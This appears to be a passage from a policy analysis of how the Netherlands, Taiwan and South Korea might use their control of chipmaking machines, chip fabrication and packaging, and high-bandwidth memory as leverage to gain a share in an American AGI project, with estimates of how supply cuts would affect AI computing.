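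Washington would hurt itself by doing this, because Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers also need the machines to make chips for American buyers. But if the Dutch had already cut those chipmakers off, Washington would have little left to lose.

Germany could also stop production of the machines, because Zeiss has a monopoly on their mirrors. A Dutch threat would be more convincing with German support. A German government that disliked the plan could undermine it by offering the mirrors to a future competitor.

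### When a cut would reach AI computing

The Netherlands could withhold new machines, or the parts, software and engineers that keep existing ones running. The two measures would take effect at very different speeds.

If deliveries of new machines stopped on 1 January 2027, AI computing capacity would be unaffected for 15 to 18 months, until around the middle of 2028. A machine arriving that January would have needed perhaps six months of installation and testing. Processing a wafer then takes about four months, packaging and server assembly perhaps two more, and getting the finished chips running in a data centre another three to six.

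The loss would then build slowly. Chipmakers had bought roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025 and will have about 365 by the end of 2026. ASML's plans would raise the total to about 450 in 2027 and 560 in 2028. Freezing it at 365 would leave chipmakers 19% short of the planned number after one year and 35% short after two. Allowing for the delay, the supply of new chips to data centres might be 19% below plan in mid-2029 and 35% below in mid-2030.

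These are crude estimates. They treat all EUV machines as equal, although new ones print more wafers an hour than old ones, so the real loss could be larger. But chipmakers could reduce the loss by moving wafers from phone processors to AI chips. The number of EUV machines is growing by only about a fifth a year, while AI computing has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Most of that growth must have come from better designs and from wafers that used to serve other products. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced wafers, few will be left to divert, and new machines will matter more. Dylan expects ASML to become a key bottleneck as demand for computing grows.

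Servicing and upgrades, which ASML reports together, brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of its sales. If ASML stopped sending engineers and spare parts, machines would fail one at a time as parts wore out. Chipmakers have their own technicians and stocks of parts, but none has had to run a large set of EUV machines without ASML, so any estimate of the failure rate is a guess.

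If a tenth of the machines failed within three months, the chip shortage would reach data centres 12 to 15 months after the service engineers left. That is only slightly sooner than with a freeze on deliveries, but the loss could grow much faster because it would reduce existing output as well as planned growth. Chipmakers would also see their production fall within weeks or months, and the US government would hear about it immediately. Withdrawing servicing is therefore the better threat for a government that wants a quick answer.

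Either threat would have to extend well beyond the United States. Only 12% of ASML's machines went there in 2025, by number, according to Tom's Hardware, while South Korean customers accounted for 25% of sales and Taiwanese customers for 22%. Most of the chips in American data centres come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, so an embargo on plants in the United States alone would mainly hurt Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona site. To slow an American AGI project, the Dutch would have to refuse machines or servicing to Taiwanese and Korean companies that had done the Netherlands no harm, or get those companies to promise not to supply the project, and either would be hard to justify to the Taiwanese and South Korean governments.

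### American and Japanese alternatives

Nikon competes with ASML in immersion DUV machines but has no EUV product. Canon has spent years working on nanoimprint, which presses a stamp into the coating on the wafer instead of exposing it to light. Nanoimprint doesn't need EUV's tin, lasers and mirrors, but the stamp has to withstand repeated contact without losing details only nanometres wide. Dylan describes this as an unsolved problem and reports that analysts do not expect nanoimprint to replace EUV soon for the most advanced chips. Engineers have also proposed writing patterns with many electron beams at once, or using materials that arrange themselves into patterns, but these approaches also have problems.

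Two American start-ups, Substrate and xLight, have attracted more attention recently. Substrate announced in October 2025 that it was developing a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, and that it aimed for volume production in 2028. xLight is developing a new light source, also based on an accelerator, and the Commerce Department agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in the company. But xLight intends its source to work with ASML's machines. If xLight succeeds, its source will replace a part that already comes from San Diego, and the United States will still need the rest of the machine from Veldhoven.

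Chipmakers' orders are probably better evidence of when a substitute will arrive than the start-ups' schedules. Customers who are already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 do not seem to expect one by then. After building a working prototype, a competitor would still have to supply a chipmaker with dozens of machines that print accurately all day, along with parts and trained engineers to support them. Even with generous American funding, doing this in ten years would be quick. AI that speeds up engineering could shorten this, though building factories and testing the machines would still take time.

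### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The best evidence on Dutch leverage comes from a dispute over sales to China. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, and Washington then wanted the Dutch to restrict those too.

The United States had two legal tools for acting alone. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to goods that contain no American parts. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods in which American content exceeds a set share of the value. If the Commerce Department sets that share at zero, a single controlled American part is enough for the rule to cover a product.

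In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and began pressing its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told an interviewer in November that Washington could not simply impose changes "because the Americans need us too." In January 2023 President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House. Later that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit sales of immersion machines.

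The Dutch controls of June 2023 required a licence for immersion machines that could align one chip layer with the layer below to within 1.5 nanometres, which covered ASML's three most advanced models. In September the government granted ASML licences to keep shipping some of these machines to China until January 2024. The company reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

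In October 2023 the United States went further and set the de minimis threshold at zero for a group of older immersion machines, accurate to between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if they were meant for advanced chip production. ASML now needed American permission to sell these Dutch machines for that purpose. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, met ASML's chief executive in November, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the advanced models. In September 2024 it brought the older machines under its own licensing, so the American rule no longer applied to them. In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control the re-export of ASML machines from third countries.

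The former officials Dylan interviewed broadly agreed that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. One former American official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

#### Evidence that the Dutch had leverage

The October 2022 controls hit American companies first, especially Lam Research, and officials described them as a way to win over the Dutch. Alan Estevez, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, publicly called them a "down payment". The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese chipmakers manage without EUV.

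The Dutch also gained time. Five months passed between the deal and the Dutch controls, and the licences then allowed several more months of sales. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that the United States had forced it to act.

Officials on both sides said that control of ASML mattered. They also mentioned the skill of a small Dutch team, its close work with the company and Rutte's personal involvement.

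#### Evidence that they had little

Dylan finds the case against more convincing. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so they were at most partly a concession. The months of delay were part of the deal, because the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. The extra sales to China ended soon after American officials learned of them.

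Several of the former American officials regretted not pushing harder. One called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". Most said they had not used it earlier because of the Biden administration's commitment to its alliances, and some worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

That last finding relies on recollections, and former officials may be reluctant to admit that they worried about a small ally. The concern about American parts also reflects some Dutch leverage, though it would take years to use. If ASML could replace Cymer's light source over ten years, Washington would lose much of its power over the company, and some officials evidently took that possibility into account.

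A larger limit is that Washington asked the Dutch to stop selling to China, and the Dutch never threatened to stop selling to America. The talks show that controlling a chokepoint did not protect the Dutch from pressure when they were not threatening to use it. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if a Dutch government made future deliveries conditional on a share in an AGI project. Dutch views of China were also hardening anyway, so The Hague had less reason to fight than it might have over its own access to AGI. Still, the officials who considered open retaliation did not expect it to work. One said it would need a tolerance of risk that the Dutch had not shown, and another found it hard to see them winning the exchange that would follow.

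### Two tests in 2026

In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. In response, some Europeans called for restricting ASML's exports to the United States. This was much closer to the threat that allies would need to enforce a share, because it targeted American access to the machines. But the Dutch government did not adopt the idea, and Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days, after talks with Rutte, by then secretary general of NATO. Financial markets had fallen and the European Union was preparing its own tariffs, so there is no good way to tell whether the calls to restrict ASML's exports had any effect.

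The second test continues. On 2 April, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend its own controls to their equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

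The bill would also end the servicing of machines already in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on them. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales. Supporters think slowing Chinese AI justifies that loss, while critics expect Chinese engineers to take the machines apart and copy them. Beijing could retaliate by restricting raw materials, and new Chinese decrees threaten penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

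The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, while the bill was pending, but the dispute continued. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill. It objected to such extraterritorial reach between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November, "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it." His immediate aim was to get the bill removed from the annual defence bill, to which its supporters had attached it. Ten Dutch lawmakers proposed a motion asking the European Commission to publicly reject the export bill's extraterritorial parts.

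Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposal "extremely unwise" on 2 December, beside President Macron in Paris. The next day, The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that the parliament had written to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect. Jetten then announced his own direct appeal to Congress.

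By 8 December the bill looked less likely to pass this year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Gallego still expects enough support for tighter limits on exports to China, so the Dutch may have won a delay and perhaps a narrower bill.

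The Dutch have so far responded with letters, visits and appeals to European partners. Neither IO+ nor Xinhua reports any threat to withhold machines from American customers, even though the bill could cost ASML about a fifth of its sales. Some critics in the Netherlands complain that the government has let Washington push it around despite having Europe's strongest geopolitical leverage. The government may have judged that using that leverage would do more damage to the Netherlands, which fits what Dylan's interviewees said about the earlier talks.

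### The five tests applied

The results differ for new machines and servicing.

| Test | New machines | Servicing and parts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | Probably ten years or more | Several years, with some routine work replaceable sooner |
| Delay | 15–18 months, then a gradual loss | About a year for AI computing, but weeks or months for chipmakers |
| Relative loss | Probably greater for the Netherlands | Probably greater for the Netherlands |
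| Control | Dutch export licences, but American light sources | Dutch licences for parts, but many engineers work abroad |
| Continuing need | Yes, while chipmakers are expanding | Yes, while the machines are running |

ASML's reputation rests on how long its machines would take to replace, and it does extremely well on that test. It also does well on continuing need. The Dutch government could in principle license each year's machines and spare parts only while the United States kept its side of a bargain, so it would still have leverage after machines were delivered.

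Dutch leverage is weakest on relative loss and control. ASML matters far more to the Dutch economy than its sales do to the American one, and Washington could retaliate through the Cymer factory, finance or security. The Hague also has limited control over servicing. ASML engineers in Arizona work under American law, and if The Hague ordered the company to withdraw, Washington could order it to stay or try to hire its staff.

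A Dutch government acting alone could therefore probably be well compensated for its cooperation, and perhaps get a modest right that would be a small concession for Washington, such as guaranteed access to frontier models. It would struggle to get votes on how the project is run. If it expected AGI by the middle of 2028, its only remaining threat would be to stop servicing existing machines, because a freeze on new ones would come too late to affect AGI's development.

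## Taiwanese chip fabrication and packaging

Almost every AI accelerator passes through Taiwan, even if its processor began as a wafer in Arizona. A halt to shipments from the island would therefore affect data centres in a few months, whereas a halt to Dutch chipmaking machines would take more than a year. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its survival, and TSMC is moving part of its work there.

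### What rivals cannot yet match

Chipmakers lose some chips to stray particles and printing faults, and the share of chips without any faults is called the yield. If the faults fall at random, the yield is roughly e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of faults per square centimetre.

| Faults per cm² | Phone chip (1 cm²) | AI processor die (8 cm²) |
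|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

A chipmaker with 0.3 defects per square centimetre could still make phone chips profitably, but it would get only a fifth as many perfect AI dies as a competitor with 0.1. Designers limit the loss by adding spare circuits, so that they can switch off a defective part of a die and sell the rest. Even so, a low defect rate matters more for AI processors than for almost any other product, which helps explain why their designers have stayed with TSMC.

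Packaging adds its own losses. TSMC calls its process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It makes a thin base layer with very fine wiring, bonds the processor dies and memory stacks to it side by side, and mounts the result on a larger base that connects to the circuit board. A mistake near the end ruins working parts. If each of Blackwell's two dies and eight memory stacks attaches correctly 99% of the time, 90% of the packages work, but that falls to 74% if each attaches correctly 97% of the time.

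Packages are also getting bigger. A standard lithography machine can expose about 858 square millimetres at once, and TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October that he thought no other company could do this yet, according to the call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. TSMC is developing packages nine and 14 times the area a machine can expose at once.

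Money alone would not close the gap quickly. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment this year, so a rival would have to catch up while TSMC keeps expanding.

### How much Arizona makes

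Industry estimates commonly put TSMC's share of leading-edge logic, the most advanced processors, at about 90%. Akimitsu estimates that TSMC also does close to 90% of the packaging that AI accelerators need. Arizona plants do a small part of the fabrication and none of the packaging.

TSMC does not publish its capacity in Arizona, but it announced in 2020 that the first plant would process 20,000 wafers a month. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 5 nanometres and below brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue. If wafers accounted for $40 billion of the quarter's $46.7 billion in sales, and an average wafer from these processes cost $20,000, TSMC made about 460,000 of them a month. Arizona's 20,000 would be 4 or 5% of that total, all made on a 4-nanometre process.

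The first plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. So TSMC can reproduce its methods abroad, at least with its own engineers. It has been slower to move its newest methods there, as the schedule below shows.

| When | Arizona | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 nm in volume | 3 nm already in volume |
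| Late 2025 | Building for second plant complete | 2 nm in volume |
| 2027 | 3 nm, from the third quarter | 2 nm capacity more than doubles |
| 2028 | First packaging, at the earliest | A14, the generation after 2 nm |
| By 2030 | 2 nm and A16, an improved version | A13 and A12, improved versions of A14 |

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on 4 December but has not said when it will start production, or when A14 will reach Arizona (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). The third plant could beat the table's schedule. It should begin receiving machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026), and going from installation to production takes up to a year (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, 2025). Packaging is further behind. Work on the first packaging plant had only just begun in April,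 and the overall construction timeline extended beyond 2030 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026). Meanwhile, TSMC is turning former sugarcane fields in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, 2026).

Until the Arizona packaging plant opens, TSMC will still add the base layer and memory, mount the package and test it in Taiwan, even for wafers made in Phoenix.

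### If shipments from the island stopped

Arizona could make more AI processors than one would expect from its 4 or 5% share. About 60 Blackwell dies fit on a wafer, and each accelerator needs two. If 50 of the dies are good enough to sell, each wafer supplies 25 accelerators, and a plant making 20,000 wafers a month could supply dies for 6 million accelerators a year. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is 15 million H100-equivalents, three quarters of all the AI computing power chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

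Apple would object, because it is getting more than 100 million chips from the plant this year. If these average one square centimetre, about 600 fit on a wafer, so Apple is using around 14,000 of the plant's 20,000 wafers a month. In an emergency, the American government could give those wafers to Nvidia.

All the dies would then need packaging. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico and Malaysia, and Samsung and the American company Amkor have some in South Korea, but a Blackwell package designed for TSMC's process would need redesigning and testing before another company could make it. Samsung and Intel face a similar delay with the processors, because a die laid out for TSMC's transistors and wiring will not work on another company's process. Engineers usually need a year and a half or more to convert a large design and get it into production. Samsung and Intel could keep making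 chips already designed for their own plants, including the AI chips Samsung makes for Tesla.

The table below shows a rough scenario in which all Taiwanese shipments stop on 1 January 2027 and Washington gives AI priority everywhere else. Epoch AI's growth figures imply that accelerators use a little over 50,000 wafers a month in 2026. The scenario assumes that, without the cutoff, wafer use would have grown by half each year and better chip designs would have supplied the rest of the growth in computing. Capacities are given in thousands of wafers a month that could go to AI accelerators, and are guesses based on announced plans.

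| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | 25 | 45 | 80 |
| Samsung | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| Intel | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| All processor wafers | 25 | 70 | 170 |
| Wafers that plants outside Taiwan could package | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Planned use without a cut | 75 | 110 | 250 |
| Finished accelerators, as a share of plan | 13% | 27% | 48% |

Without the packaging shortage, the last row would be about 33%, 64% and 68%. So in the first two years, the packaging shortage accounts for more than half of what outside plants could have supplied but did not. An American negotiator worried about Taiwan would get more security from early packaging lines than from another wafer plant.

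If the buyer had planned 2.5-fold growth each year and these replacements arrived gradually, its total stock of computing would be 44% of the planned level after one year, 30% after two and 38% after four. The shortage would be worst two to three years after the cut.

The real figures could be much worse. The Arizona plants depend on their Taiwanese parent company for experienced engineers, process improvements and some supplies, and might struggle to expand at all if cut off from it. The scenario also assumes that enough Korean memory still arrives. The figures could also be better, because ASML could send the machines ordered for Taiwan to plants elsewhere, and a frightened government might build faster than any company has so far.

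#### A faster threat than lithography

If finished accelerators stopped leaving Taiwan, server factories would run out of them within weeks. Data centres' computing capacity would keep growing for about four to seven months as they installed servers they had already received. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September, but this would help little, because much of a chipmaker's inventory is unfinished wafers, which would be stuck in Taiwan.

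If a Taiwanese supply cut and a Dutch freeze on new machines began on the same day, the freeze would take 15–18 months to have any effect in data centres. By then, the Taiwanese cut would have reduced the stock of computing to about a third of the planned level.

Taiwan's leverage is greater than the Netherlands' at first but runs out sooner. American and Korean plants could replace about half the lost accelerators in four years, while a competitor to ASML would probably need ten years or more.

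### Tariffs and the trade terms of 2026

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The order exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and the public sector, according to *美 상무장관 "미국서 만들면 관세 없다"⋯반도체 관세 준비* (황, 2026). The order also raised the prospect of a second, broader round of tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production.

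The data centre exemption let $143.2 billion of processing units enter the United States almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A review that could have removed the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. A week later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that companies that produce in the United States would pay no tariffs and that the rest should expect them, as The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

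The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 tied chip tariff exemptions to how much capacity Taiwanese companies build in the United States. It also cut the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. A Taiwanese company building an American chip plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is finished, so a company has to keep building to keep the larger allowance. A plant for 20,000 wafers a month would cover 50,000 imported wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

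In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion directly, and Taiwan would support another $250 billion of investment in the rest of the chip supply chain, according to U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC's part has grown quickly. It had committed $65 billion before Trump's second term, added $100 billion in March 2025 and added another $100 billion in July 2026. The total of $265 billion should pay for 12 chip and packaging plants. (At the groundbreaking in December Trump said $365 billion, and TSMC corrected the figure.)

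It is hard to say how much of this the tariffs caused, but they seem to have played a part, since TSMC made two additions of $100 billion in 17 months under a president threatening tariffs. TSMC had already chosen Arizona in 2020, and the Biden administration later supported the project with grants. The company moved the second plant's opening from 2028 to 2027 because American customers had urged it to, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC gave up little by promising this money. Asked in July when the new plants would open, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

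The deal has not ended the pressure either. In November the US trade representative proposed a duty of up to 15% on Taiwan under Section 301, a separate law on unfair trade practices. Chips, computers and servers would be exempt, but Washington kept the option of a duty of up to 25%, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. TVBS's *產能過剩301調查 對台課15%未達標恐飆25% 報告點名半導體* says Taiwan would face the higher rate if it misses its targets. A hearing will follow in January 2027. Taiwan's cabinet says it is confident that the agreement will hold.

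These negotiations are not encouraging for an ally considering an AGI bargain. Taiwan had the input that American AI companies needed most urgently and agreed to help move it to the United States. In return, it received tariff relief but no rights over American AI.

### Keeping the newest processes at home

Taiwan's government has tried to limit the move. Officials long applied an "N−1" rule, under which a Taiwanese chipmaker's plants abroad had to use a process at least one generation behind its best at home. In late 2025 they described a stricter "N−2" rule, which requires a two-generation gap. A 2025 change to Taiwan's industrial law also strengthened the government's power to block large foreign investments on security grounds.

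Arizona's record fits N−1 better than N−2. Its first plant began making 4-nanometre chips when 3 nanometres was the newest process in Taiwan. Its second will start making 3-nanometre chips almost two years after Taiwan began making 2-nanometre ones. By 2030 Arizona should have the 2-nanometre and A16 processes, and Taiwan should have A14 and improved versions of it. Officials could count this last gap as one generation or two, depending on how they treat A16, so they have room to declare almost any reasonable schedule compliant.

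The gap is wider when measured in years. The 3-nanometre process will reach Arizona almost five years after it entered production in Taiwan, and the 2-nanometre process will take three to five years. TSMC is also building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. Lutnick has said he wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called impossible. The rule is holding in the sense that Taiwan will stay ahead, although each new process seems to move abroad eventually.

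But the rule is poorly suited to a bargain over AI because it keeps only the newest process in Taiwan, and AI designers tend to adopt a process after phone makers have paid for its early problems. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre process, which Arizona already has. Its successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona will have next year. The rule therefore leaves the United States able to make last year's AI processors. Those processors currently go back to Taiwan for packaging, but packaging is moving out of Taiwan too.

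TSMC has its own commercial reasons to let competitors do some of the packaging. In July it said that packaging was still in short supply and that competitors' entry would help it sell more wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. But Taiwan's government can no longer stop the packages that Intel makes in New Mexico.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. The argument is that the world needs Taiwan's chips so badly that China would hesitate to attack and the United States would have to intervene if it did.

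AI has strengthened the American part of this argument. In the scenario above, within a year of losing Taiwan the United States would have less than half the computing it had planned, and no amount of money would quickly restore it. Even a president who didn't care about Taiwanese democracy would have that reason to stop China from taking the island. The argument also explains why many Taiwanese worry about chipmaking in Arizona, since the United States would lose less by staying out of a war if it could make its own accelerators.

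Critics reply that Washington may end its dependence on Taiwan without doing much more to defend it. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as a vulnerability, and American officials from both parties have used similar language for years. The tariffs and the trade deal follow from this view. An invasion could also destroy the chip plants, scatter their engineers or cut off their electricity, so the United States could lose the chips even if it won the war.

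Recent American behaviour gives limited support to the idea that Taiwan's chips shield it. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter critical of Trump, reports that he had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi Jinping in May. Trump also said that a war "9,500 miles away" was the last thing the United States needed. American data centres depended on Taiwan more than ever at the time. This does not prove that the United States would stay out of a war, but if dependence guaranteed protection, the weapons should have been relatively easy to approve.

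Even if the shield works, it gives Taipei little to bargain with. The shield rests on what the United States would lose if China attacked, and that loss would occur without Taiwan doing anything. To win a share in an AGI project, Taiwan would have to threaten to cause a similar loss to the American economy itself, which American protection is supposed to prevent. Washington could respond by delaying weapons or making its intentions towards Taiwan even vaguer, and Taipei would have to consider that Beijing might be watching for such a quarrel.

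Taiwan has shown some willingness to use chips against a weaker country. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended them within days to allow talks. South Africa plays no part in Taiwan's defence, so the episode is weak evidence of how Taiwan would treat the United States.

Taiwan's threat to withhold chips would be more believable if American protection had already gone, because its government would have much less to lose. But Taiwan would then be negotiating alone, next to China, when it was least able to enforce any concessions it won.

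### The five tests applied

| Test | Result for Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Replacement time | About four years to restore half the planned supply, and longer for the newest processes |
| Delay | Weeks for server factories, four to seven months for AI computing |
| Relative loss | Much greater for Taiwan, because its security is at stake |
| Control | Strong over packaging on the island, weak over Arizona |
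| Continuing need | Yes, but falling as American packaging opens |

Taiwan probably does best of any country in the supply chain on delay, but it may do worst on relative loss. A Taiwanese government that confronted Washington would risk the country's survival, whereas a Dutch government would risk its economy.

Taiwan's government is TSMC's largest shareholder, with about 6%, and can license exports from the island, but foreign investors own most of the company. TSMC has become more open about the bargaining power that its lead gives it (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). It uses that power commercially, to earn a gross margin of about 66% and to insist on running any plant it shares with a customer. In October it was discussing such an arrangement for Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant.

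Taiwan may find it easier to use its power to approve technology transfers than its power to cut off chip supplies. Washington wants A14 and advanced packaging in the United States, and Taipei can delay or refuse approval while shipments continue, which would be much less provocative than an embargo. It could bargain again over each new process, every two or three years, for as long as Taiwan stays ahead. In exchange for approving A14 in Arizona, for example, it could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models, or for American help in building a large data centre on the island. If Washington changed its mind, Taiwan could hold on to a data centre more easily than to promised access, though the data centre would be more exposed to China.

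So far Taiwan has used this permission to get tariff relief. It may have good reasons, since a 25% duty would hurt Taiwanese exporters now and access to AGI is still hypothetical. But approval for packaging will be worth much less by about 2030, when American lines could be packaging a large part of the country's accelerators. Taiwan would have to ask for rights before then. Forethought's plan would not give it a founder's vote, and it is in no position to insist on one.

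## Korean high-bandwidth memory

Like Taiwanese packaging, Korean memory goes into most AI accelerators, and losing it would affect data centres within months. But South Korea's two memory makers have an American competitor, Micron. Although Micron is much smaller, it considerably weakens any threat Seoul could make.

### Why an AI processor needs it

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read all the weights in use, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Suppose these take up 100 gigabytes, far more than fits on the processor. A server with twelve ordinary memory modules can read about 600 gigabytes a second, so it could read the weights only six times a second, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

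HBM is faster mainly because it has more connections. An ordinary module has 64 data lines, while a stack of HBM4, the current generation, has 2,048. Samsung's version carries 11.7 gigabits a second on each line (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*), or about 3 terabytes a second per stack. With eight such stacks, a processor could read the same weights about 240 times a second. Connections this dense work only over a few millimetres, so the memory has to sit inside the processor's package.

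Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 racks a month of its Vera Rubin system, which is built around the Rubin processor. Each rack has 72 processors, and each processor has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks, as 박 (2026) calculates in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

### Making a stack and getting it approved

HBM starts as DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches thousands of tiny holes through each wafer, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then bonds eight or twelve memory chips in a stack on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 78% of twelve-layer ones. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM,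 according to 卜's *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*. The whole process takes about half a year.

Samsung makes its own base dies. SK hynix made its own through HBM3E, the previous generation, but TSMC now makes them. A halt to Taiwanese shipments would therefore also stop production of SK hynix's newest memory.

Nvidia's qualification tests cover the memory stack's speed, heat and errors, both on its own and after it is bonded to a processor. Samsung finished developing its twelve-layer HBM3E in early 2024 but did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. Even SK hynix, the market leader, had a problem with HBM4's data signals that delayed customers' approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. A company that had never made HBM would probably need several years.

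### Three suppliers in two countries

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Shipments, 2026 | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Shipments, 2027 (forecast) | 39% | 40% | 21% |

The revenue shares come from *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026), and the shipment shares from *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). Both use estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that cover every generation of HBM. HBM3E still earned most HBM revenue in the second quarter. Samsung is probably ahead in HBM4, which it began shipping commercially in February, months before SK hynix reached full production. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export data that Samsung passed SK hynix in total HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion.

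Samsung's share of revenue was only 15% in the second quarter of 2025, so an established memory maker can take customers from another within a year. This matters to Nvidia, which can use the competition between the two companies when it negotiates. It matters less to a bargain between governments, because Korean companies supply about four fifths of the world's HBM whichever of them leads.

### The shortage of 2026

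The world's DRAM makers had more than $192 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). That was almost five times as much as a year earlier, although memory shipments grew by only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year and 68% next year.

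Manufacturers can use the same wafers for HBM or ordinary DRAM, and the price of ordinary DRAM has risen so much that HBM is now less profitable. HBM averages $1.74 a gigabit this year. DRAM as a whole averaged $1.90 in the third quarter, and ordinary DRAM needs only a third of the wafer area per gigabit. SK hynix moved some of its HBM4 capacity to ordinary memory when approval was late. HBM buyers have to match what manufacturers could earn from ordinary DRAM, which helps explain why TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027.

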